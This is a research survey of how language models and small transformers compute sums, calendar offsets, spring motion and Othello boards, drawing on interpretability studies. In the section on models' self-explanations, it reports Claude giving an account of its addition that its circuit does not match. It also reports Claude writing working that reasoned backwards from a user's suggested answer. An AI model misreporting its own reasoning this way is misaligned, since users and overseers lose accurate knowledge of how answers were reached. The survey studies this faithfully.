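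The researchers predicted that the first digit would be right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 88% with four. Gemma scored 97.1% on sums of two numbers and Mistral 94.6%, and both improved slightly when the prompt included a worked answer to another sum. The match is less exact than it looks, because the prediction treats all 19 column totals as equally likely. With random digits, the most common total is 9, which comes up a tenth of the time, so the rule should give about 95% for two numbers and 85% for four. Accuracy still fell roughly as predicted when the researchers added more numbers, up to eleven, though the models did somewhat worse than the prediction with eight or more.

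Tests on sums chosen to separate the cases are more convincing. Mistral and Gemma did well on the first digit of sums such as 252 + 163, where the tens alone decide the carry. They struggled when the tens added to 9 and the units decided the carry, as in 246 + 155 and 256 + 142, even though the second sum has no carries. Consistent with this, just before the models wrote the hundreds digit, a probe could identify the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

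Llama-3 writes three digits in one token, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers. The model was accurate when a carry into the thousands came from the hundreds column, as in 111,721 + 111,435. It did much worse when the carry started in the tens and passed through a hundreds column that summed to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634. It therefore looks ahead only one digit, even though it reads and writes three at a time. The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most about eight billion weights. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

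### Carries as estimates

A more recent model, Qwen3-4B, does contain information about carries, though not quite in the form a pupil would use. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the model as it added three ten-digit numbers. At each digit of the answer, probes trained on the final layer could recover the current column's total, the carry into it, the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit, even when the model was about to make a mistake.

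The carry seems to start as a continuous quantity, which Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add to 14 and the units digits to 11. Measured in hundreds, these are 1.4 and 0.11, so the potential is 1.51. Rounding it down gives a carry of 1, which makes the hundreds digit 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. In a map of the model's activity, sums with the same column total lie along a thread, in order of their potential. The thread passes from one answer digit to the next as the carry rises from 0 to 1 to 2.

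Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the potential with some error and then rounds it. If so, its mistakes should be off by one and occur when the potential is close to a whole number, as they found. This account also fits the errors that Baeumel and colleagues describe. For 147 + 255, the potential at the hundreds digit is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so underestimating it slightly would lose the carry. A one-digit lookahead would be a crude version of the same estimate that keeps only the first term.

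The evidence that the model uses the carry is still indirect. The column's total and the answer digit determine the incoming carry, so a probe is likely to find it in any layer that holds both. Wen and colleagues showed that the probes' readings contain useful information by using them to detect and correct many of the model's mistakes, but they did not change the carry inside the model to see whether the answer changed too.

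### Comparison with column addition

Column addition correctly predicts that models use base 10. Several models represent the last digit separately, and Haiku adds last digits with something like the table that pupils memorise. This counts slightly more than it did in the small transformers that received every digit separately, because here a model has to learn that the symbol 36 ends in 6. The prediction is still an easy one, because the text is in base 10 and Fu's experiments with other bases show that the numeral system is enough to produce the periods, without any lessons. Column addition also doesn't predict a representation of the whole number's size, which is just as important in Haiku and in the helix.

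The intermediate quantities only partly match those in the school method. Qwen represents the column total, and Haiku represents at least its last digit. None of these accounts includes a 1 carried from one column to the next. Haiku and the helix method don't need one because they handle the size of the whole number. Mistral and Gemma seem to estimate the carry from one neighbouring column, and Qwen seems to estimate it from all the columns to the right. Pupils learn to estimate too, but usually to check an answer they have already worked out, whereas Haiku uses its estimate to get the tens digit.

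The order of steps matches the school method least. In Haiku, the size and the last digit develop side by side, and the models that write one digit at a time start with the leftmost. But a model may work out the digits in a different order from the one it writes them in. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B holds both digits of a two-digit answer before it writes the first. They took cases where two answers shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the part of the activity that has no direct effect on the digit about to be written. Gemma still wrote the 5, but in 77.6% of cases the next digit it favoured was the one from the other answer. For answers of this length, the model has worked out the units before it writes the tens, as a pupil would, but it writes the units second.

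## Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Such questions are modular additions, and an obvious picture for them is a clock face with months in place of hours. Some language models do arrange the months in a ring, but Llama's addition doesn't seem to use the ring.

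### Rings of days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of features that together form a shape. It found the days of the week on one circle and the months on another, in calendar order, in both models. In Mistral, the word "winter" falls between December and January. These circles fit even the strict reading of the clock face, unlike most circles in small networks trained on modular addition.

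To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly completed 143 of 144 prompts about months and 29 of 49 about weekdays, while Mistral completed 125 about months and 31 about weekdays. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has both circles.

At the word for the starting day or month, they then moved the position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the activity with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in all the activity from a question about the other day or month. When they tried positions inside and outside Mistral's circle of weekdays, the answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle.

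A natural guess was that the models find the answer by rotating around these circles. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in Mistral's later layers, after subtracting everything that the starting day and the number of days explained separately. They suggested that the models might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm. However, they intervened only on the starting day, so their results don't show how a model combines it with the number of days.

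### Finding where the addition happens

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For steps forward of at most one full cycle, the model got 82% of months, 92% of weekdays and 97% of hours right. They also tested steps of up to two cycles and separated the questions that run past the end of the year, week or day.

| Task | Up to one cycle ahead | Up to two cycles ahead, without wrapping round | Up to two cycles ahead, wrapping round |
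|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 100% | 61% |

On a ring, the step from December to January is the same as any other, so four months after November should be no harder to work out than four months after January. Questions that wrap around also tend to involve larger numbers, which explains some of the drop in accuracy. But accuracy on months was 68% even when the sum was only between one and two cycles.

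Feucht and colleagues used *interchange interventions* to find where the model combines its inputs. In this form of patching, a proposed algorithm predicts the new answer. They considered the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, they might patch from "three months after January" into "one month after July", which normally gives August. The answer should become February if they copy the starting month, October if they copy the number of months, and April if they copy the answer.

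A quantity may occupy only a small part of the model's activity, so the researchers trained a search to find that part. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the search looked for at most 16 directions along which copying had the predicted effect. The researchers repeated the search throughout the model's 32 layers, at the last token before the answer, and tested the results on pairs of questions not used in the search.

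Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month, day or hour gave the predicted answer in at least 93% of tests, and copying the number to add did so in at least 95%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while copying the answer worked in 85% of tests for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. For ordinary sums such as 6 + 8, the answer also appeared at this layer.

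### Moving a sum between questions

These interventions don't show whether layer 18 holds February or the number 14, since either would lead to the same answer. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two by patching between calendar questions and ordinary sums.

Researchers first copied the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months. If the model converts ordinary sums to months, it should answer February whatever the question was. At layer 18, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. The equivalent tests for weekdays and hours succeeded at least 40% of the time.

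Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model answer 14. Patches from month questions produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that those errors occur because calendar sums are small, so the model doesn't need to represent their hundreds digit. The patch never made the name of a month more likely.

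The model output different numbers for calendar questions with sums of 3 and 15, although both sums mean March. On a ring of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same position, so a model that found March by moving around the ring would not have produced a 15 to pass on. The researchers also ran their search separately for each task, so the search could not have learned to translate between months and numbers.

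### Neurons with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Llama does use circles for the addition, but their periods don't match the calendar's. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, similar to those earlier researchers had found for ordinary numbers. With the same probes, they also found circles when Llama answered calendar questions. For August plus six months, four of these circles would give the following positions, shown with the ring of months for comparison.

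| Period | Position of 8 | Position of 6 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 (ring of months) | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The numbers 14 and 4 fall at the same points on the first three circles, so the model also needs a longer period or some other record of the sum's size.

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer-18 MLP, write strongly to the directions that hold the result of an ordinary sum. By the same criterion, 16 of them are important for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period found by the probes, and none has a period of 7, 12 or 24. For example, a neuron with a period of 10 responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, and its activity for seven months after June resembles its activity for seven hours after 06:00.

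Each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. The Clock algorithm needs a multiplication step like this, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had been unable to isolate. The outputs of the neurons in each group point in different directions on their circle, and only their combined output points roughly to the sum's position.

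The researchers tested the neurons by switching them off, and then by switching off all the others in the layer-18 MLP. The calendar results below are for questions that move forward by at most one cycle.

| Task | No intervention | 28 neurons off | All others in the layer off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
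| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of what the layer contributes on all four tasks. But the model still performs well above chance without them, so other parts must contribute too. Feucht and colleagues also suspect they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only these 28 neurons mainly harmed performance on sums of two large numbers.

Two of the neurons have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

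Goodfire, the company where some of the team work, gives a plain-language account of the research in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It explains that the model shares neurons between tasks because it has a limited number of weights, so training favours reusing the same ones for related tasks. The small networks that learned modular addition had no other task, so they had no ordinary addition to reuse.

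### The right sum and the wrong month

In many of its wrong answers about months, Llama adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum to the right month. For example, twenty months after October gives a sum of 30 (10 + 20), which must be converted to June. When Feucht and colleagues took month questions that Llama had answered wrongly and patched them into ordinary addition problems, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases.

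The conversion gets less reliable as the sum grows. For months, accuracy was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the conversion works. The model may have learned separately that 13 means January, 14 means February and so on, and learned the larger numbers less well.

The model's weakness at explicit modular arithmetic is consistent with this. Feucht and colleagues asked it questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" and found that it did poorly with most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. It did worse on these than on the calendar questions, even when the sums covered the same range. Engels and colleagues found the same weakness earlier in Llama 3 8B and Mistral. These models evidently lack a reliable general method for reducing a sum by the modulus, which they could have used for both kinds of question.

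Weekdays fit the account less neatly because it is unclear which number stands for which day. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to be 1, but when they patched between weekdays and ordinary sums, the results made sense only if Monday was 5. In another experiment, the numbering that worked best made Saturday 0 and Monday 2. They suggest that the model has no consistent numbering because people have no standard one, but say they do not understand how it numbers the days. The neuron experiments are better evidence that weekday questions use the shared addition, because they don't depend on the numbering.

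### Limits of the evidence

Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the answer by setting the circles directly. For "four months after March", which has a sum of 7, they moved each circle to the position for 6 and expected the answer to change from July to June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, results varied between questions: they could steer "seven months after January" to most of the months they tried, but largely failed with "three months after January".

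Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Patching between sums and calendar questions required no such amplification, so the evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum is stronger than the evidence that these circles fully represent the sum.

This evidence all comes from one model with eight billion weights. Nobody has repeated the patching on Mistral, where Engels and colleagues found a clear circle for the answer, so Mistral could still be computing the answer by rotating around that circle. Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that move forward in time, and Llama's accuracy depended on the wording. When they asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy fell from 81% to 19% before any intervention.

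### What the calendar ring does

The findings of the two groups are compatible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ring is present at the word for the starting day or month in nearly every layer. Moving a point on this ring should change which number goes into the sum and therefore change the answer, as Engels and colleagues found it did in similar models. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. That ring may result from converting the sum back to a day or month.

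A model can have a ring without using it to calculate. Karkada's theory derives the ring of months from how often month names occur together in text, so a model could learn the ring from sentences that contain no calendar arithmetic. This would also explain why GPT-2 has the rings but can't answer calendar arithmetic questions.

The ring of weekdays may not work like a dial either, where a hand can stop between two marks. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days stand for times of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3° round the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

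They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to the next or previous day on the ring changed the predicted time by about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the ring, associated with early and late hours, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

Goodfire describes the weekdays as a circle in both Llama's internal representations and its output. Gupta and colleagues also found that the output changes smoothly as a point moves round the circle, but only when they moved it in a late layer, close to the output. When they moved it in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Weekdays are separate categories, so this may not apply to quantities that vary continuously,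 such as colour.

The clock metaphor correctly predicts that Llama represents the months on a ring, in calendar order. But Llama adds by computing an ordinary sum as an intermediate quantity, rather than by rotating around the ring as the metaphor might also suggest. A probe that found the ring would support the prediction about representation, but could easily be mistaken for evidence that Llama adds by rotation.

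### People who number the months

*The linguistic transparency of first language calendar terms affects calendar calculations* (Bassetti, Clarke and Trenkic, 2018) reviews evidence that English speakers usually recite the months in order and count them, so they don't necessarily picture a ring. They take longer to count backwards or to reach a more distant month, and doing another verbal task at the same time interferes with their counting.

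Chinese speakers usually count months with arithmetic, because the months are numbered in Chinese. November is "eleven month", so to find the month seven months later, they add 7 to get 18, then subtract 12 to get 6, which is June. Crossing the end of the year slows them down because it adds a subtraction, but going backwards or further ahead doesn't.

The names of calendar units seem to matter more than culture. In a study by Huang, Chinese adults calculated with numbers when using the solar calendar but recited a list when using the traditional lunar one, whose units have names such as "heavy snow", though they reported knowing both equally well. But Bassetti and colleagues found that Chinese speakers who had learned English later in life still calculated with numbers when tested in English.

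Llama also calculates with numbers when the question is in English, and it makes most of its mistakes on questions that cross the end of the year, where Chinese speakers slow down. Errors and response times are different measures, but in both cases the crossing seems to require an extra step. Someone who assumed that Llama numbers the months would therefore have correctly predicted the 14 and the difficulty of wrapping round. They would also have predicted that Llama subtracts 12, which nobody has yet tested.

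## What models say about how they add

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95 from 36 + 59, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is column addition, the method taught in school, but the circuit they had traced in Haiku has no carried 1. The taught method therefore predicts the model's explanation much better than its calculation.

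### Explanations given after the answer

Haiku gave its answer in one word before the researchers asked for the explanation. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, so the explanation and the circuit concern the same calculation. The first step of the explanation, 6 + 9, resembles the model's lookup of the last digit, but the explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size.

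Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation of addition doesn't match how it adds because it learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to calculate without such help, because training on "36 + 59 =" favours whatever internal steps lead to 95. Anthropic offers this only as a possibility, but it is plausible because nothing in this kind of training compares the explanation with the circuit.

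Even if Haiku did carry a 1, its explanation would be weak evidence of it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a report can demonstrate introspection only if it depends on internal states that can't be inferred from the input. Anyone who knows column addition could write Haiku's explanation from the problem 36 + 59 alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it learned to say so in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

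### Working written before the answer

A model can use the steps it writes before its answer as intermediate quantities, because they become part of its input as it continues. An explanation written after the answer cannot affect that answer.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication. In 8493 × 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, which carries a 2. When they changed the written 2 to a 4, the model gave 59471 instead of 59451, the same error a pupil would make by misreading the carry.

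But the model did not use everything it wrote. In 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 affected the next written digit but not the product, apparently because the model copies a number when it multiplies by 1. Shortcuts like this were the largest group of failures when Zhu and colleagues changed steps in multiplication.

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models have the answer before they write any steps. One problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, probes could identify A only 18% of the time and B about half the time. While it was writing, they identified each at least 97% of the time. Eight other models gave similar results. Patching activity at the written steps, but not at the question, could change the final answer.

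Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the calculation. They show that the model works out B and then A, but not how it gets 5 from 2 and 3. Similarly, a model that writes out column addition in full still has to find the sum of 6 and 9 internally, perhaps with a lookup feature like Haiku's.

The steps a model writes can also differ from the calculation it performed. Anthropic asked Claude to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude, which can't easily calculate this cosine, wrote that it was 0.8. The researchers found features for dividing 4 by 5 in its circuit, so it had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

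### Looking for carries inside Olmo-3

A model that writes out column addition could keep a carry in its internal activity, its written working, or both. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in both places in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published copies from three successive stages of training. The first copy had learned from example responses, the second had also learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, and the third had also learned from rewards for answers that a program can check.

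The models added numbers of two, four and six digits, sometimes giving only the answer and sometimes writing out their reasoning first. Dalton searched the public data from the three stages for a sample of 196 of the longer sums and found only one, so the models are unlikely to have memorised those answers from that data.

Probes found some information about carries, and about as much in the first model as in the final one. Just before the models started writing, the probes correctly identified whether a carry entered a column 71% of the time in the first model and 74% in the final one, averaged over all layers. Always guessing the more common case would have been right 57% of the time. Two thirds of the way through the written working, the probes did little or no better than such guessing. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that probes were much more accurate in another model, identifying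 carries in three-digit sums almost perfectly by layer 19.

Dalton then tried to change the carries by copying activity between sums that differ in the carry into one column. For example, copying the carry from 1239 + 2149 = 3388 into 1236 + 2142 = 3378 should change the second answer to 3388. An intervention counted as a success only if the model gave the whole predicted answer.

Dalton first trained a search on 1,024 pairs to find which part of the activity to swap. In 64 tests on new pairs, swapping this part produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the first model and 12.5% in the final one. The part was not very specific. It took up about half of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and in the first model, swapping it changed other digits in more than a third of the tests.

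Dalton also patched all the activity at the eight tokens just before the relevant column, at a layer chosen using a separate set of sums. In 64 tests, this never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the activity along the direction the probes found had no more effect than pushing it equally far in random directions.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with circuits for single digits. If researchers copy the tens-digit circuit's activity from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578, the tens digit should change from 7 to 2. If the circuit also controls the carry, the hundreds digit should rise from 5 to 6. The paper finds that the circuits for different digits work largely independently, and suggests that other parts of the model handle carries.

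Dalton stresses that these failures do not show that the models lack carries or never use them. Carry information could be spread over more tokens or layers, or be in a form the methods can't isolate. The search could have missed the right part, or Dalton could have intervened in the wrong places. The models may also have no separate quantity that corresponds to a carry, in which case there would be nothing to swap.

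### Changing the written working

Changing the written working had clearer effects. Dalton took 77 sums for which all three models had produced complete working, gave each model's working to all three, and then asked for the answer. The final model's working led to more right answers than the earlier two models' working, whichever model received it. Given the same working, the three models did about equally well, so the later training seems to have improved the working the model writes more than its ability to use it.

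The models did not always need the working, however. In a separate test on 100 sums of two and four digits, the first model got 99% right with no working, 96% with the final model's and 89% with its own. In ten of these sums, the first model's working led to a wrong answer, although both models could answer correctly without it. Given this working, the first model repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final model seven times. The working clearly influenced the answers, but Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the steps, checked them, or just copied a result.

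Asking for written reasoning raised the final model's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1% on a larger set that included six-digit sums. This was the only statistically significant gain among the three models, but it was not significantly larger than the first model's gain. The figures exclude unfinished responses, which were common when the final model worked on long sums.

To find out whether the models rely on the carries they write, Dalton took working written by the final model, blocked attention to particular statements in it, and let each model continue from there. Blocking a statement that applies a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did not do substantially more damage than blocking a random statement. The models could still read the earlier statement that produced the carry, so Dalton next blocked both. The table gives the percentage of sums the models got right with both statements blocked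 and, for comparison, with two random statements blocked.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Two random statements blocked | Both carry statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Middle | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Dalton mainly measured whether the digit in the column that needed the carry changed. In the final model, blocking the carry statements changed that digit significantly more often than blocking random ones did, but the result for the first model was uncertain. Blocking the carry statements also changed digits in other columns and made some responses less likely to finish, so the missing carry may not account for all the errors.

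Writing out the steps does not bring a model steadily closer to the answer, either. When Dalton interrupted the working and asked for the answer immediately, the models were often right before the first step, much less often in the middle, and often right again near the end. A half-finished column sum may lead a model to give an intermediate result instead of the answer.

### Training models to describe themselves

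Researchers have also tried to make models' descriptions of themselves more accurate, though not yet for arithmetic. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the results of patching experiments. For example, a model had to predict whether its completion of "Paris is the capital of" would change, and to what, if researchers copied in activity from "Rome is the capital of".

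Qwen3-8B predicted 5% of its own results exactly before this training and 64% afterwards. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 54% when trained to predict Qwen's results. Qwen's advantage suggests that it has some access to its own internals, but an outside model could learn most of what Qwen learned. The method also requires researchers to do the patching first, to supply the right answers.

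*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found that models could accurately report how much weight they had learned to give different attributes when making choices, even without training on such reports. Training models to give these reports made the reports more accurate, including for other kinds of decisions.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how a model develops the ability to describe its own choices accurately. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products, such as washing machines, for 100 fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. When models described their choices accurately, the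 same layer mattered most for choosing and for describing. When their descriptions were inaccurate, the layer that mattered most for choosing came later.

Random preferences are a good test because the model cannot have read a correct description of them, whereas it has probably read the textbook explanation of addition many times.

### How accurately people report their methods

People do not always describe their arithmetic accurately either. Some children in Siegler's research misreported where they had started counting, though solution times in another of his studies broadly supported children's reports.

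Adults' reports of how they add can also help explain their performance. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people judged whether sums such as 7 + 4 = 12 were correct. When they had to do a second task at the same time, fewer reported counting and more reported remembering the answer. This change of strategy partly explained the results.

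In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges agreed on how to classify 97% of children's reports. This agreement shows that the reports were clear, but not that they were true.

Unlike Haiku, people often report using something other than the school method. In *Give or Take*, participants said they remembered the answer for 63% of additions and counted for another 24%.

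*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses research on human introspection that distinguishes reporting what you paid attention to during a task from explaining why you reached a conclusion, which takes further inference. A child who adds by thinking "7, 8, 9" can report those numbers. When Haiku was asked about 95, it had written no steps to report. A model that writes its working first can repeat those steps accurately, but it may still be wrong about how it carried out each one.

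A model's fluent explanation of textbook addition is good evidence that it knows the taught method and can apply it to particular numbers. If the model writes the same steps before its answer, it may also use them to get the answer. Researchers can test this by changing a carried digit in the written steps and checking whether the answer changes to match.

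## Physics, board games and word problems

Researchers have also used human methods to form hypotheses about networks that do more than basic arithmetic. Small transformers that predict the motion of a spring seem to compute a quantity from a textbook method. A transformer trained on the board game Othello represents the board, but it doesn't sort the discs into black and white as people do. A language model trained on word problems identifies which quantities it needs before it writes anything, though not by working back from the question. Networks that add up absolute values often use methods the researchers hadn't expected.

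### A mass on a spring

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark trained transformers to predict the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass bouncing on a spring. Its position *x* obeys the equation

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²*x* = 0

where ẋ is the velocity, ẍ is the acceleration, γ is the amount of damping (friction) and ω₀ determines how fast the mass oscillates. In the main experiments γ was zero, so the mass never slowed down. Each transformer received the position and velocity at regular intervals of length Δ*t* and had to predict the next pair. The spring and the interval varied between examples, so the network had to infer their effects from the earlier points.

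Physics students learn to solve this equation exactly, which gives the position as a combination of sine and cosine waves. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to do this, so they considered three numerical methods from textbooks, which calculate each point from earlier ones. All three use a matrix *A*, which turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change.

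| Method | How it finds the next point | Quantity to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Combines several earlier points and their rates of change | *A*Δ*t* |
| Taylor expansion | Starts from the last point and adds a series of smaller and smaller corrections | Powers of *A*Δ*t*, such as (*A*Δ*t*)³ |
| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the last point by a matrix that gives the exact result | *e*^(*A*Δ*t*) |

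Suppose ω₀ is 1 and the mass starts at rest at *x* = 1. A quarter of a cycle later, its position is 0 and its velocity is −1, and the matrix exponential gives exactly these values. A Taylor expansion that stops at the third power gives −0.23 and −0.92. For a much shorter interval of 0.1, the same expansion is correct to five decimal places.

To decide what would count as using a method, the researchers first studied an easier task, predicting *y* = *wx* from earlier pairs of *x* and *y*. A network could work out *w* and multiply by it. But if *x* doubles from one pair to the next, it could also just double *y*, without ever computing *w*. From this task they derived four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

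1. A probe can read the method's intermediate quantity from the network's activity.
2. Networks that represent this quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity explains nearly all the variation in some part of the network's activity.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The researchers tested 25 transformers with one to five layers. To intervene, they replaced part of each network's activity with values calculated only from the quantity in question. The matrix exponential did best on all four criteria.

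| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe result (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with the network's performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of activity explained | 42% | 53% | 78% |
| Networks that still beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The researchers also calculated the replacement values for a slightly different interval and checked whether the network predicted as if its data had come from that interval. The matrix exponential again worked best.

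This is probably because the intervals were often long, up to a full cycle, and the other two methods are accurate only for short ones. Those methods still scored well above zero, but this doesn't mean the networks used them. They got similar scores on the first and third criteria when Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activity from the matrix exponential alone.

The match is in the intermediate quantities. The experiments don't show how a network gets the matrix from the earlier points. They also don't clearly distinguish using the matrix from using the solution students learn. Without damping, the matrix consists of the sines and cosines in the exact solution for a single interval, so a physicist who restarted that solution at every point would use the same matrix.

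The comparison included only the three listed methods. With damping, all three together explained less than a quarter of the activity. One possible explanation is that the network used a method "outside of the hypothesis space". Another is that predictions need less precision as the motion dies away.

Networks trained only on damped springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict springs with so much damping that they return to rest without oscillating. The formulas students learn for the two cases look different, since only one contains sines and cosines. The researchers therefore suspect that the networks use a numerical method that covers both.

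### Black and white, mine and theirs

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had to predict the next move from only the names of the squares already played, such as C5, with no description of the board, the colours or the rules.

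The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another version was trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

A person following a list of moves would picture the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers then used the nonlinear probes to change one disc on Othello-GPT's internal board. Its predictions mostly changed to fit the new board, averaging 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT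 represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports almost the same gap, with 98.6% compared with 74.5%.

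The opening of a game shows why the labels matter. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and captures D5, which leaves E4 as the only white disc. White could now play C4, because D4 would be trapped between C4 and E4. For White, D4 is "theirs" and E4 is "mine". Suppose White plays C6 instead and recaptures D5. The disc on D4 is still black, but it is now Black's turn, so its label changes from "theirs" to "mine".

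To recover the colour of D4 from a network that uses relative labels, a probe has to combine the label with whose turn it is:

| Whose turn | Relative label of D4 | Colour of D4 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Theirs | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Theirs | Black |

A linear probe can only add a score for the turn to a score for the label. The two rows where D4 is black contain each turn and each label once, and so do the two rows where it is white. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so no linear probe can score both black rows above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can do this, which explains the first result.

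Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the relative labels by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to its activity, which changed its predictions as accurately as the earlier, more complicated intervention. They warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, but add that the relative labels make sense in hindsight because the game is the same for both players. With relative labels, one test for whether C4 is legal works for either player, whereas colours would require two. The rules also refer to a player's own discs and the opponent's, so someone who predicted from the rules instead of the colours could have chosen the right labels. As with multiplication modulo a prime, a simple pattern had looked complicated because researchers described the data in a familiar way.

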